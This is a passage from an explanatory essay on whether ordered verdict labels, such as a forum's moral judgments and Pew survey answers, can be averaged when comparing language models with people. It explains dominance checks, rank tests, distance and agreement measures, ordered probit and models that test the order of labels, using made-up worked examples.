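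With codes from 1 to 5, the students have a higher mean than the Marines, 3.62 against 2.75. But Marines are more likely than students to be never sad and also more likely to be always sad, so "students are sadder" misdescribes the groups. Cumulative shares can also cross in a sample by chance. Schnuerch and colleagues therefore offer a statistical test that compares four possibilities: the distributions are identical, one is a uniform shift of the other, one dominates the other less regularly, or neither dominates.

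Crossing shares are also informative. In the example with "wrong", "acceptable" and "good", the shares cross because the model uses both ends of the list more than people do. Kaplan and Zhao (2025) show that such a crossing is some evidence that opinions in one group are more spread out, even if that group has uniformly higher standards than the other for moving up a label. A researcher could report that the model's verdicts are more extreme than people's without deciding how far "good" is from "acceptable".

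The dominance result treats each label as a single point. If "acceptable" covers a range of opinion, the model's "acceptable" verdicts could sit lower in that range than people's, and we could not tell from the order of the labels. Bond and Lang make this objection to happiness research, including studies that use ordered regression models to estimate a latent scale behind the answers. In the version of their paper published in 2019, they examined nine prominent areas of that research and rejected the conditions needed to rank two groups by average happiness from the answers alone.

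A less demanding approach is to require only that a result hold across plausible codings. *How Much Does the Cardinal Treatment of Ordinal Variables Matter?* (2021) develops a method for testing whether an estimate holds under a chosen range of increasing recodings. In our example, a researcher could report that the model is more lenient provided that the step to "good" is more than three quarters of the step to "acceptable". Readers could then judge whether that condition is plausible, which they can't do from the means of 1.00 and 1.05 alone.

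### Labels without an order

Nominal labels can be recoded in any one-to-one way, including by multiplying every code by −1. This reverses the sign of every difference between means, so not even the direction of a difference is meaningful. An earlier example also reversed a coding, but the conclusion stayed the same because we knew which end of the scale was harsh. Nominal labels have no harsh end, so we can't adjust the interpretation to match the new coding.

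In Pew's figures on drinking alcohol, Americans moved from "not a moral issue" to "morally acceptable" between 2022 and 2025, while the share answering "morally wrong" did not change. If "morally acceptable" is the most lenient answer and "not a moral issue" comes next, the 2025 answers dominate the 2022 answers, so Americans became more lenient under every increasing coding. If those two answers swap places, Americans became harsher under every such coding. Someone who declines to order them can say only that people moved from one to the other. The forum's verdicts have the same problem, because researchers could put them in several orders.

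### What to report instead

The simplest alternative is to report every label's share for people and for the model, including refusals and answers such as "not enough information". Readers can then score the labels however they like, or not at all. In the example, the shares show without any scoring that the model gives both "wrong" (35 percent against 20) and "good" (40 percent against 20) more often than people do.

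The total share of each label does not show how individual cases were judged. Two judges could each label half the cases "wrong" and still disagree on every case. A transition table shows such disagreements by sorting the cases by human verdict and then by the model's verdict. The made-up table below covers 100 cases and has the same totals as the example.

| Human verdict | Model: wrong | Model: acceptable | Model: good | Total |
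|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 18 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Acceptable | 15 | 22 | 23 | 60 |
| Good | 2 | 2 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 35 | 25 | 40 | 100 |

The model mostly agrees with people about conduct they call wrong or good. Nearly all the disagreement concerns cases that people call acceptable, 38 of which the model calls wrong or good instead. If we accept the order of the labels, we can also count how often the model is more lenient than people (25 cases) and how often it is harsher (19). These counts don't depend on how far apart the labels are. Stevens's later list of methods for ordinal data, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, includes the sign test, which checks whether such an imbalance could easily be chance, and here it could. Because the count treats a move from "wrong" to "good" like any other move up, it shows how often the model is more lenient but not by how much.

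A researcher can use a chi-square test to check whether two sets of shares differ. The test compares each count with the count we would expect if people and the model drew their verdicts from the same distribution. With 100 independent verdicts from each, we would expect 27.5 "wrong", 42.5 "acceptable" and 30 "good" verdicts on each side. Squaring each gap between actual and expected counts, dividing by the expected count and adding up the results gives 25.2. Chance alone would produce a value above 6.0 only about one time in 20. The order of the labels doesn't affect the result, so the test works for nominal labels but cannot show the direction of a difference. When people and the model judge the same cases, the verdicts are paired, and the researcher needs a version of the test for matched data.

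Some tests based on ranks still average or subtract the label codes before ranking. In *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, Syiem and Velloso (2026) reviewed 94 papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Of 257 tests that compared several groups or conditions at once, 71 were analyses of variance, which average the codes. Another 60 used a rank method that averages the original codes before ranking. Syiem and Velloso also warn against the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common choice for paired verdicts, because it subtracts one code from the other before ranking the differences.

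Syiem and Velloso do accept the rank-sum test, which pools all the verdicts, ranks them from harshest to most lenient, and compares the average ranks of the two groups. With 100 verdicts each from people and the model, the 55 "wrong" verdicts share an average rank of 28, the 85 "acceptable" ones share 98, and the 60 "good" ones share 170.5. People average 98.5 and the model 102.5, so the model comes out slightly more lenient, and recoding the labels with any other numbers in the same order gives the same result. *Ordinal data* objects that ranks are scores too. In this example, the ranks put "good" 72.5 above "acceptable" and "acceptable" 70 above "wrong", so the second step is 1.04 times the first, which is above the break-even point of 0.75. Those distances depend on how many verdicts each label received, not on how lenient the labels are.

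### Distance and agreement

Researchers often summarize the gap between two distributions in one number with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. In the example, the distance between people and the model is (0.15 + 0.35 + 0.20)/2 = 0.35, so at least 35% of the model's verdicts would have to change for its distribution to match the human one. This measure treats all labels as equally far apart, which suits nominal labels but ignores the order of ordinal ones.

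An order-based distance grows with each step a verdict has to move. It equals the absolute difference between the cumulative shares at each step, multiplied by the size of that step and summed over all steps. The table compares the two distances for changes from the human shares of 20, 60 and 20 percent.

| Change | New shares | Total variation | Order-based distance, steps of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
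| 10 points from "wrong" to "acceptable" | 10, 70, 20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 points from "wrong" to "good" | 10, 60, 30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Turning condemnation into praise seems a bigger change than turning it into acceptance, and only the order-based distance reflects this. That distance assumes equal steps between labels. If the step to "good" is *t* instead of 1, the last entry becomes 0.10(1 + *t*). This is larger than 0.10 for any positive *t*, so the change to praise still ranks as the larger one, but it is twice as large only if *t* = 1.

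Two distributions can differ a lot even when their means are close. The order-based distance uses the earlier formula for the difference between means, but with absolute values. The two measures therefore have the same size unless the cumulative shares cross, in which case the difference between means is smaller because positive and negative differences cancel. In the example with crossing shares and codes of 0, 1 and 2, the means differ by 0.05 while the order-based distance is 0.35.

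Agreement measures involve the same choice. Krippendorff's alpha is

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

where *D*ₒ is the average disagreement between verdicts on the same case, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement we would get by pairing all the verdicts at random. Nominal alpha counts every mismatch as 1. Interval alpha uses the squared difference between the codes.

In the five made-up forum cases from the first section, the human judges and the model chose different labels three times, so nominal *D*ₒ is 0.6. The ten verdicts form 45 possible pairs, 35 of which contain different labels, so *D*ₑ is about 0.78 and alpha is about 0.23, which is poor agreement. With the labels coded from 0 for NTA to 3 for YTA, each of the three mismatches is one step, so *D*ₒ is still 0.6. But *D*ₑ rises to about 2.78, because random pairs often combine NTA with YTA, and alpha rises to about 0.78. A reader who doubts those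 codes has no reason to accept the higher figure, so anyone reporting alpha should state which version they used.

### The Pluralistic Moral Gap

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared the full distribution of forum verdicts on each case instead of only the most popular verdict. They collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and 684,360 direct replies. Because language models have trained on the forum, the researchers had a model rewrite each post as a neutral story and kept only the stories that it never recognized as coming from there. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma.

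The researchers kept only replies that said NTA or YTA and relabeled these as "acceptable" and "unacceptable". They then asked each model about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it, and took the absolute difference between the human and model shares of "acceptable". With two labels, this is the total variation distance. The average over all dilemmas was about 0.25 for OpenAI's models and 0.22 for a panel that pooled answers from several companies' models.

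The gap widened where people disagreed. In the most evenly split dilemmas it was about 34 points for OpenAI's models and 30 for the panel, and even the best models often gave the same answer nearly every time. A model that always sided with the majority would show this pattern, with a gap of 5 points where 95 percent of people agree and 45 points where 55 percent do. Russo and colleagues reduced the panel's average gap from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 in dilemmas with little consensus, by prompting models with sets of values that people had invoked on similar topics.

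Part of any such gap is noise. If we drew two random groups of 32 answers from the same evenly split population, their shares would differ by about 10 points on average, so even a perfect model would not score zero. Averaging the absolute differences across dilemmas doesn't remove this noise, because chance differences in opposite directions cancel only if they keep their signs. The 5-point figure is below this level, which is puzzling if Russo and colleagues computed it dilemma by dilemma, as they did the others.

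Russo and colleagues kept only two labels, NTA and YTA, which can also affect the result. They state that these make up 98.6 percent of all verdicts, but the separate shares they give, 63 percent and 27 percent, add up to 90. They therefore dropped either 1.4 percent of the verdicts or 10 percent. If they dropped 10 percent, 70 percent of the remaining verdicts would clear the narrator. Among all verdicts, that share would be 63 percent if every dropped verdict was ESH and 73 percent if every one was NAH. An error of up to seven points is not trivial beside a gap of 22. A study of moral disagreement also has particular reason to keep ESH and NAH, because they mark cases where the two sides share the blame or neither deserves any.

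Because two labels have only one step between them, every coding that ranks "acceptable" above "unacceptable" gives the same direction of difference. Russo and colleagues could therefore have reported signed differences without breaking Stevens's rules. Instead, they took absolute values, which gave the same score to a model that is 25 points too lenient in every dilemma and one that is 25 points too lenient in half of them and 25 points too harsh in the rest. The paper's only evidence of direction is a remark that when models settled on one answer in contested dilemmas, it was usually "acceptable".

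### The cost of refusing to average

People who use a chatbot for advice may want to know whether it will excuse them too easily, and a developer may want to know whether a new version has become harsher. Neither can find this out from a distance of 0.22, because it doesn't show whether the model is too lenient or too harsh. If a model was already too lenient and the new version was even more so, the developer would learn only that the distance had grown.

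Counting labels can show the direction of a difference when there are only two labels, when cumulative shares don't cross, or when the question concerns a single label, such as how often the model outputs "wrong". Longer lists of labels give the shares more places to cross, and *Ordinal data* warns that anyone who takes the invariance rule seriously must get used to most comparisons being undefined. Counting can't determine whether the model with 35 percent "wrong" and 40 percent "good" is more lenient overall.

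Defenders of the invariance test can reply that the verdicts contain no answer, and that any answer from a mean score comes from the numbers assigned to the labels. That is true of the verdicts alone, but researchers usually know a little more than the order of the labels. Few people would accept a coding in which the step from "acceptable" to "good" is a thousand times the step from "wrong" to "acceptable", yet under the invariance test that coding can block a conclusion just as any other can. Stevens was less strict than many who cite him. He admitted that averaging ordinal data often leads to "fruitful results" and thought that banning it would probably serve no good purpose. He wrote that means of ordinal data are in error to the extent that the steps are unequal, which leaves open how large the error is in practice.

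## The case for averaging coded labels anyway

Many statisticians never accepted Stevens's rules. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argue that limiting a researcher's methods by level of measurement does not work, because averages of ordinal answers have often been useful in science and decision-making. People who defend averaging for this reason still have to explain what a researcher may conclude from the average, and their explanations differ.

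### The statistician and the football numbers

The best-known defense is a story. Lord (1953), in *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*, imagined a retired professor who sells cloth numbers for football shirts from a vending machine. The numbers only identify players. The freshman team buys 1,600 of them and complains that they are too low, and the professor wonders whether someone has tampered with the machine. A statistician finds that all the numbers put into the machine have a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0, while the freshmen's have a mean of 50.3. The gap, measured in standard errors, is

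(54.3 − 50.3) / (16.0 / √1600) = 4 / 0.4 = 10

Whatever the shape of the distribution, a random sample's mean falls as far from the population mean as the freshmen's did less than one time in 100. The professor protests that you can't add up football numbers, and the statistician answers that "the numbers don't know that". The professor then draws over a billion random samples, and only two have means as far off as the freshmen's.

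Williams writes that the assumptions behind statistical analyses "rarely include assumptions about levels of measurement". A *t*-test, which compares two means, relies on assumptions about how the observations arose and how they vary. In *Resolving the 50-year debate around using and misusing Likert scales*, Carifio and Perla replied to Jamieson with simulations of the *F*-test, which compares several means. The test stayed accurate unless the data severely violated its assumptions. *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales* relies on a review by Geoff Norman, a researcher in medical education. Norman used real and simulated data to argue that parametric tests like these work on ordinal answers and are generally more robust than the nonparametric alternatives.

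All this supports testing for a difference in means, but it does not show that the mean measures leniency. In the earlier example, people's verdicts were 20 percent "wrong", 60 percent "acceptable" and 20 percent "good", and the model's were 35, 25 and 40 percent. Suppose each side gives 10,000 independent verdicts. With codes of 0, 1 and 2, the model's mean is 0.05 above people's, a gap of 4.7 standard errors. With codes of 0, 1 and 1.5, it is 0.05 below, a gap of 6.1 standard errors. Both tests correctly rule out chance, but the sign of the difference depends on the number assigned to "good".

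Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, explain that the statistician's conclusion is still sensible because it concerns the machine. The numbers only identify the players, but their mean indicates how far the machine is biased towards low numbers, and Zand Scholten and Borsboom argue that it does so at the interval level. On their account, Lord's story obeys Stevens's rule. Nobody in it infers that the freshmen are worse players, which would be like inferring leniency from a mean of arbitrary codes.

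Velleman and Wilkinson draw a different lesson from Lord, namely that the level of measurement depends on the question. They describe a reception where guests received raffle tickets numbered from 1 in order of arrival, and ticket 126 won. One guest used the winning number as a name when she compared it with her own ticket, then as a count when she remarked that the room didn't seem to hold 126 people. Velleman and Wilkinson advise researchers to analyze the data first, then check whether the conclusion requires a scale that the data could plausibly have.

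Under that advice, researchers may average the codes but still need to defend them. The guest could treat 126 as a count because she knew how the organizers had handed out the tickets. A researcher who concludes that a model is more lenient on average needs some similar knowledge of how far "acceptable" is from "good".

### Adding up many answers

Carifio and Perla also argue that a sum can have properties its parts lack, as a molecule has properties its atoms lack. In their view, a Likert scale of at least eight reasonably related items produces interval data even if the single items don't. An evaluation with hundreds of moral cases has more than enough items, but a dispute over a gaming chair and one over a mother-in-law's car expenses may not be related enough to measure one attitude. The argument gives less support to averaging answers to a single survey question, such as Pew's on gambling,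 because they say researchers should only very rarely analyze one item alone.

Averaging over many cases reduces errors that vary from case to case, since these tend to cancel. If the coding puts two labels too close together or too far apart, that error is the same every time, so adding more cases doesn't remove it.

### Three models in a circle

A researcher who distrusts numeric codes may use rank tests instead. The statistician Thomas Lumley, whose blog carried *Ordinal data*, thinks this only hides the problem. He points out in *Why there's no such thing as an ordinal test* that the order of the labels applies to single answers, while researchers compare groups of answers. As in the earlier comparison of deaths with heart attacks, the order alone doesn't determine how many small changes outweigh a large one.

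The rank-sum test still gives an answer. In effect, it finds which of two groups more often has the more lenient verdict when one is drawn at random from each. The three models below are made up, and the labels come from Pew's question about people's morals.

| Model | Very bad | Somewhat bad | Somewhat good | Very good | Mean with codes 1, 2, 3, 4 | Mean with codes 1, 2, 3, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
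| A | 40% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| C | 0% | 55% | 0% | 45% | 2.9 | 3.8 |

A's verdict is more lenient than B's 60 percent of the time and harsher the other 40 percent. B's is more lenient than C's 55 percent of the time and harsher the other 45 percent. By this standard A is more lenient than B, and B than C, so A should be more lenient than C. But C's verdict is more lenient than A's whenever A's is "very bad", which is 40 percent of the time. It is harsher only when C's is "somewhat bad" and A's is "very good", which is 0.55 × 0.60 = 33 percent of the time. (They tie in the other 27 percent.) C therefore comes out more lenient than A, and the comparisons form a cycle instead of a ranking. The most lenient model by mean score depends on the coding, but each coding does produce a ranking.

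*Rock, paper, scissors, Wilcoxon test* (2013) illustrates the same effect with four dice designed by the statistician Bradley Efron. Each die beats the next one with probability 2/3, and the last beats the first with the same probability.

Ranking all three models in one pool avoids the circle, but the result depends on how many verdicts each model supplies. With 100 verdicts from each, A has a higher average rank than B, but if C supplies 300 instead, B ranks higher on average, even though A's and B's verdicts are unchanged. *Laws and Orders* (2025) describes this dependence on group sizes for a set of three dice.

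Circular rankings are probably a minor danger in most evaluations. *Another update on non-transitive dice* (2024) summarizes a mathematical result about dice with randomly chosen faces. When three such dice have different means, the rank test almost always puts them in the same order as their means. When the means are equal, knowing that the first beats the second and the second beats the third tells you almost nothing about whether the first beats the third. The result assumes roughly even distributions, but verdicts are often distributed unevenly.

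With only three ordered labels, a circle can't occur at all. If *w*, *a* and *g* are a model's shares of "wrong", "acceptable" and "good", some algebra shows that the rank-sum comparison always orders models by

(*g* − *w*) / (1 + *a*)

In the running example, this is 0 for people and 0.05/1.25 = 0.04 for the model, so the model counts as slightly more lenient. The formula gives the same value to every model with equal shares of "good" and "wrong", as does averaging codes of 0, 1 and 2. A researcher who uses the rank test to avoid weighing praise against condemnation is therefore still doing so.

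Lumley's more general claim rests on a theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu. *Ordinal data, metadata, and models* explains that, under fairly mild conditions, any method that ranks all possible groups consistently must reduce each group to a single number. *Rock, paper, scissors, Wilcoxon test* concludes that researchers therefore can't avoid giving every observation a numerical score. This goes too far, because the median label and the share of "wrong" verdicts also rank groups consistently, and neither requires a code for every label.

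The choice among these summaries depends on what the researcher cares about. Lumley gives the example of preventive asthma treatment, which raises the median medical cost because most patients pay for the drug, but lowers the mean because it prevents a few expensive complications. The mean matters to someone who pays everybody's bills. For moral verdicts, a researcher can also report the share of each verdict without ranking the models. *Ordinal data, metadata, and models* accepts that option, provided the researcher leaves the tradeoff to someone who knows the subject.

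### Codes as declared costs

A code can also represent how much an outcome matters for some purpose. Velleman and Wilkinson quote Guttman, who wrote in 1977 that "permission is not required in data analysis". A researcher needs a loss function instead, a rule for how bad each kind of error is.

A common survey question asks people to rate their own health from excellent to poor. Lumley presents a coding of 96 for excellent, 93 for very good, 76 for good, 35 for fair, 19 for poor and 0 for dead. According to *Laws and Orders*, the numbers come from people's chances of being alive and in good health later. Suppose a treatment moves one person from fair to good and ten from excellent to very good. On these codes, the gain of 41 outweighs the loss of 30. With codes from 5 for excellent to 1 for poor, the gain is 1 and the loss is 10. The first coding has a stated meaning, so anyone can argue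 about whether it suits the decision.

Moral verdicts can have codes of this kind. Imagine a moderator who uses a model to find harmful posts and treats one missed harm as three false alarms. Two models check the same 100 posts, with these made-up results:

| Model | Missed harms | False alarms | Cost if a missed harm counts 3 | Cost if a missed harm counts 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 15 | 27 | 23 |
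| Y | 8 | 5 | 29 | 21 |

The average penalty per post is 0.27 for X and 0.29 for Y, so the moderator should prefer X. If a missed harm counts *k* times as much as a false alarm, the total penalty is 4*k* + 15 for X and 8*k* + 5 for Y, so X's is lower when *k* is above 2.5. The moderator has decided how much each error matters, so nobody needs to know the true distance between the labels.

The moderator still has to state and defend the weight of three. *Laws and Orders* says that the person who should weigh such tradeoffs is often someone like the patient or a government minister rather than the statistician. Here the people who post and the people they write about might well want different weights. The average also assumes that ten missed harms are ten times as bad as one, which may be false if all ten target the same person.

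The moderator can defend choosing X, but the total penalties of 27 for X and 29 for Y don't show whether either model is harsh or lenient, because errors in both directions add to them. X has the lower penalty and is also the harsher model, since on balance it condemns 11 posts too many while Y condemns 3 too few. With different errors, the model with the lower penalty could be the more lenient one.

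### Two labels and the choice of merger

When a list has only two labels, coded 0 and 1, the mean is the share of verdicts coded 1, and the researcher needs no assumption about the spacing between labels. *Laws and Orders* treats two-valued data as the only kind with a unique ordering of groups.

Most evaluations start with more than two labels, however, and someone has to merge or drop some of them. Suppose people and a model give the following made-up shares of the forum's verdicts, with no INFO:

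| | YTA | ESH | NAH | NTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 5% | 10% | 55% |
| Model | 20% | 20% | 25% | 35% |

If we merge YTA with ESH, narrator blame is 35 percent for people and 40 percent for the model, so the model looks harsher. If we separate YTA from all the other labels, narrator blame is 30 percent for people and 20 percent for the model, so the model looks more lenient. Merging two labels is the same as coding the step between them as zero, so merging YTA with ESH treats sole blame and shared blame as equal.

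Narrator blame does have an advantage over most mergers, because each of these four labels indicates whether the narrator is at fault. These figures therefore show that the model blames the narrator more often than people do, whatever the spacing between labels. Calling the model harsher on the narrator also requires assuming that sharing the blame is as bad as bearing it alone.

For labels with an accepted order, a researcher can try cutting the list in two at every possible point. In the running example, the two cuts disagree. If all the cuts agree, the cumulative shares don't cross, and no increasing coding can reverse the order of the averages.

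### When the average is safe to use

Averages can also be safe when the shares do cross, if the researcher can rule out the codings that would reverse the result. In *On Measurement Scales*, Larroulet Philippi argues that the division into ordinal and interval scales, which the paper describes in terms of what researchers believe, is too coarse. A researcher who does not believe that two steps are equal may still be confident that neither is more than twice as large as the other. Velleman and Wilkinson report a similar objection from the statistician John Tukey, that treating slightly uneven measurements as ranks throws away much of their information.

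Suppose a second model gives 25 percent "wrong", 35 percent "acceptable" and 40 percent "good", while people give 20, 60 and 20 percent as before. If the step from "wrong" to "acceptable" is 1 and the step from "acceptable" to "good" is *t*, the model's mean minus the human mean is 0.20*t* − 0.05. For any *t* between 0.5 and 2, this difference is between 0.05 and 0.35, so the second model is more lenient than people. For the first model, the same range of *t* gives differences from −0.05 to 0.25, so the researcher can't call it more lenient or harsher than people.

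The check also works for longer lists of labels, using the earlier formula for the difference in means. That difference is lowest when each step takes its smallest plausible value where the difference in cumulative shares is positive, and its largest where it is negative. If the lowest difference is still positive, the model scores as more lenient under every coding in the range. The researcher should choose the range before seeing the results, because it is easy to find one afterwards that favors a given conclusion.

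Defenders of averaging often point to scores that predict something. For example, *Laws and Orders* reports that people's ratings of their own health predict their health over the next few years better than most things doctors can measure in person. This shows that the answers carry information, but not that the steps between them are equal. Codes of 5 to 1 and codes of 96 to 19 put people in the same order, so they do equally well at identifying who is likelier to fall ill.

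If a score is meant to predict an outcome, data on that outcome can set the spacing between labels. A researcher could code each moral verdict as the share of narrators who apologized after receiving it. The average would then estimate the share who would apologize after receiving a model's verdicts, provided narrators responded to the model in the same way. That may be worth knowing, though a verdict can prompt an apology because it is persuasive rather than harsh.

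Predictive success also does not establish the direction of bias. A constant error in the scores can leave both predictive success and the correlations between model scores and surveys unchanged, even if the error is large enough to make a harsh model look lenient.

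## The case for estimating order and spacing from the data

Counting verdict labels requires no assumption about how far apart they are, but averaging them requires a researcher to choose numbers and defend the choice. Other researchers treat the order and spacing of the labels as hypotheses about how judges use them. They assume that the labels reflect a latent scale, such as how much a judge approves of someone's conduct, and fit a statistical model of how positions on that scale become verdicts. Most of these models assume the order and estimate the spacing, but a few can also show that the order is wrong.

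### Ordered probit

Suppose a judge who reads a case forms some degree of approval, which nobody else can observe. Ordered probit assumes that over many cases these degrees of approval follow a bell curve with a latent mean *μ* and a spread *σ* (its standard deviation). The judge answers "wrong" below a first threshold, "acceptable" between the first and second, and "good" above the second. The share of each label is then the area under the curve between its two thresholds:

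share of label *k* = Φ((*τₖ* − *μ*)/*σ*) − Φ((*τₖ*₋₁ − *μ*)/*σ*)

Here *τₖ* is the threshold at the upper end of label *k*, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its mean. The lowest label has no lower threshold, so its second term is 0. The highest label has no upper threshold, so its first term is 1.

Researchers use the formula in reverse to estimate the mean and spread from the shares. In the running example, people answered "wrong" 20 percent of the time, "acceptable" 60 percent and "good" 20 percent. A bell curve has 20 percent of its area below the point 0.84 standard deviations under its mean, and 80 percent below the point 0.84 standard deviations above it, so the two thresholds are 1.68 standard deviations apart. Because the latent scale has no natural zero or unit, we can place the first threshold at 0 and the second at 1,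 which gives people a spread of 1/1.68 = 0.59 and a mean of 0.50. The language model gave the same three answers 35, 25 and 40 percent of the time, which by the same steps gives it a spread of 1.57 and a mean of 0.60.

Counting did not show which side was more lenient overall. Ordered probit estimates that the model approves slightly more on average and that its judgments are about 2.6 times as spread out.

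With three labels, the distance between the two thresholds is the unit of measurement, so the researcher cannot tell from the data whether it is large or small. With a fourth label, the researcher can estimate how far the added threshold is from the other two. The method also assumes that everyone shares the same thresholds. *Which movie is rated better* (2017), a blog post that fits ordered probit to star ratings of 30 movies, argues that this is reasonable because every rater sees the same response scale. That argument is weaker when one judge is a person and the other is a language model, because the model may need more or less approval than the person before it answers "acceptable".

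Data with only three labels cannot separate a real difference between groups from a difference in how they use the labels. Bond and Lang explain this for happiness surveys, where one group may be happier than another or may just have lower standards for reporting happiness. With four labels, they could test whether groups used the same thresholds for choosing a label, assuming that underlying happiness was normally distributed within each group. They rejected common thresholds in every test.

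### False alarms, misses and inversions

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, searched three psychology journals for articles that mentioned "Likert". Every article they found that analyzed ordinal data treated the numeric codes as measured quantities, as a *t*-test does. *Ordinal Models*, a set of teaching notes, counts 68 such articles.

Liddell and Kruschke showed that treating ordered labels as numbers can produce three kinds of error. In a false alarm, two groups have the same latent mean but different mean scores. In a miss, their latent means differ but their mean scores are equal. In an inversion, the group with the lower latent mean has the higher mean score.

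We can produce all three with two thresholds, at 1 and 2, and the codes 0 for "wrong", 1 for "acceptable" and 2 for "good". Suppose people's judgments have a latent mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About 15.9 percent of their judgments lie above the first threshold and 2.3 percent above the second. Each threshold adds one point to the score of every judgment above it, so their mean score is 0.159 + 0.023 = 0.18. Suppose a language model's judgments have a latent mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 2. The thresholds are 0.75 and 1.25 standard deviations above its mean, so 22.7 percent of its judgments lie above the first and 10.6 percent above the second. Its mean score is 0.33, which makes it look more lenient than people even though it approves less on average.

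The table keeps the model's spread at 2 and varies its latent mean.

| Model's latent mean (people: 0) | Model's mean score (people: 0.18) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | False alarm |
| −0.5 | 0.33 | Inversion |
| −1.26 | 0.18 | Miss |

The errors arise because both thresholds lie on the approving side of the scale, not because of how the codes are spaced. When a model's judgments are more spread out, more of them cross the thresholds, while its harshest condemnations still score 0, the same as its mildest.

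The check for crossing cumulative shares also does not detect the inversion. People give 84.1 percent "wrong", 13.6 percent "acceptable" and 2.3 percent "good", and the model gives 77.3, 12.1 and 10.6 percent. Counting up from "wrong", the model's cumulative shares are lower at both thresholds, so every increasing coding makes it more lenient. The cumulative curves of the two underlying bell curves cross at 0.5, but this is below the first threshold, where every judgment is labeled "wrong", so the crossing does not appear in the label shares.

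According to Liddell and Kruschke, averaging over several ordinal measurements doesn't even reduce these problems, which counts against the earlier argument for summing many items. If a model's judgments are more spread out than people's, the same error recurs in every batch of cases. They also say the problems can't be reliably detected from the coded numbers. In real star ratings for two movies, they found that a *t*-test favored one movie and ordered probit favored the other. Ordered probit matched the observed ratings much better.

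*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) cites Liddell and Kruschke for the claim that language model leaderboards produce systematic inversions by treating ordinal scores as interval data. This goes further than the evidence, because Liddell and Kruschke show that inversions occur under certain conditions, but not that a particular leaderboard meets them.

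A more common problem is missing real differences. In *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, Howcroft and Rieser (2021) fitted ordered probit to six sets of human ratings of computer-generated text to get realistic thresholds and amounts of variation. They then used these to simulate experiments comparing two text-generating systems. They ran 100 simulations for each combination of 50, 100 or 500 texts per system, 3 or 10 ratings per text, and a true difference ranging from a quarter of the average distance between thresholds to the full distance. They analyzed each simulated experiment once with an ordinal method and once with a method that treated the rating codes as interval data.

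The ordinal method was always more likely to detect the difference, especially when the difference was small and the ratings varied a lot. With 50 texts, it did about as well as the other method with 100. But Howcroft and Rieser generated the ratings from an ordered probit model, which guaranteed that the ordinal method's assumptions were true. Their simulation therefore measures how much statistical power a researcher loses by ignoring thresholds if thresholds exist.

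### Two models that can question the order

Ordered probit requires each threshold to be higher than the last, so it can't be used to discover that "not a moral issue" belongs above "morally acceptable". Two older statistical models can represent that possibility.

In 1972 the psychometrician R. Darrell Bock published the nominal response model, which starts from labels with no order. If *θ* is a respondent's position on the latent scale, the probability of label *k* is

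P(*k* | *θ*) = exp(*aₖθ* + *cₖ*) / Σⱼ exp(*aⱼθ* + *cⱼ*)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the labels and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number *cₖ* reflects how popular the label is with a respondent at *θ* = 0. The slope *aₖ* reflects how the label's appeal changes as *θ* rises, which is easiest to see by comparing two labels:

log [P(*k* | *θ*) / P(*j* | *θ*)] = (*aₖ* − *aⱼ*)*θ* + (*cₖ* − *cⱼ*)

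If *aₖ* is larger than *aⱼ*, a higher *θ* always raises the odds of label *k* relative to label *j*. The order of the slopes is therefore the estimated order of the labels.

Suppose respondents answer Pew's question about a dozen kinds of conduct, and *θ* is each respondent's general permissiveness. Suppose also that the estimated slopes on *θ* are 0 for "morally unacceptable", 1 for "morally acceptable" and 1.5 for "not a moral issue". Each one-unit rise in *θ* then multiplies the odds of "not a moral issue" against "morally acceptable" by *e*^0.5, or about 1.65. More permissive people are therefore more likely to choose "not a moral issue" over "morally acceptable", and a coding that puts "not a moral issue" in the middle has the order wrong. If its slope were 0.5, the estimates would support both the middle position and equal steps. If its slope were 1, the choice between the two milder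 answers would not depend on permissiveness, so a researcher interested only in permissiveness could merge them.

The statistician J. A. Anderson's stereotype model (1984) uses something the researcher can observe, *x*, in place of the latent position. With labels numbered from 1 to *K*,

log [P(*k* | *x*) / P(1 | *x*)] = *αₖ* + *φₖβx*, where *φ*₁ = 0 and *φ*_K = 1

For moral verdicts, *x* could be the amount of harm the conduct caused. The number *φₖ* gives the position of label *k* on a scale where the two end labels are 0 and 1. In the ordered version, these numbers must rise from one label to the next. A researcher can test the order by dropping that requirement. With three labels, an estimate of 0.4 for the middle one would support the order, while an estimate below 0 or above 1 would put it outside the other two.

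A disordered estimate may reflect the predictor and not the labels. In the running example, let *x* be 1 for verdicts by the language model and 0 for verdicts by people. The odds of "acceptable" against "wrong" are 60/20 = 3 for people and 25/35 = 0.71 for the model. The odds of "good" against "wrong" are 1 for people and 1.14 for the model. The estimate for "acceptable" is then

*φ* = log(0.71/3) / log(1.14/1) ≈ −10.7

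The estimates make "acceptable" far harsher than "wrong", probably because the model differs from people mainly by avoiding the middle label. That makes "judged by a language model" a poor stand-in for leniency. With a single two-valued predictor, the formula also fits any label shares exactly, so the data could not have contradicted it. Testing it requires a predictor with more values or several predictors, with the same *φₖ* throughout.

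Researchers can also ask people about the order directly. *State of the psychometric methods* describes a simple check that doesn't depend on a particular statistical model, in which respondents mark where each answer belongs along a line. This would at least show whether people agree on where to place "not a moral issue".

### Nine language models rate hate speech

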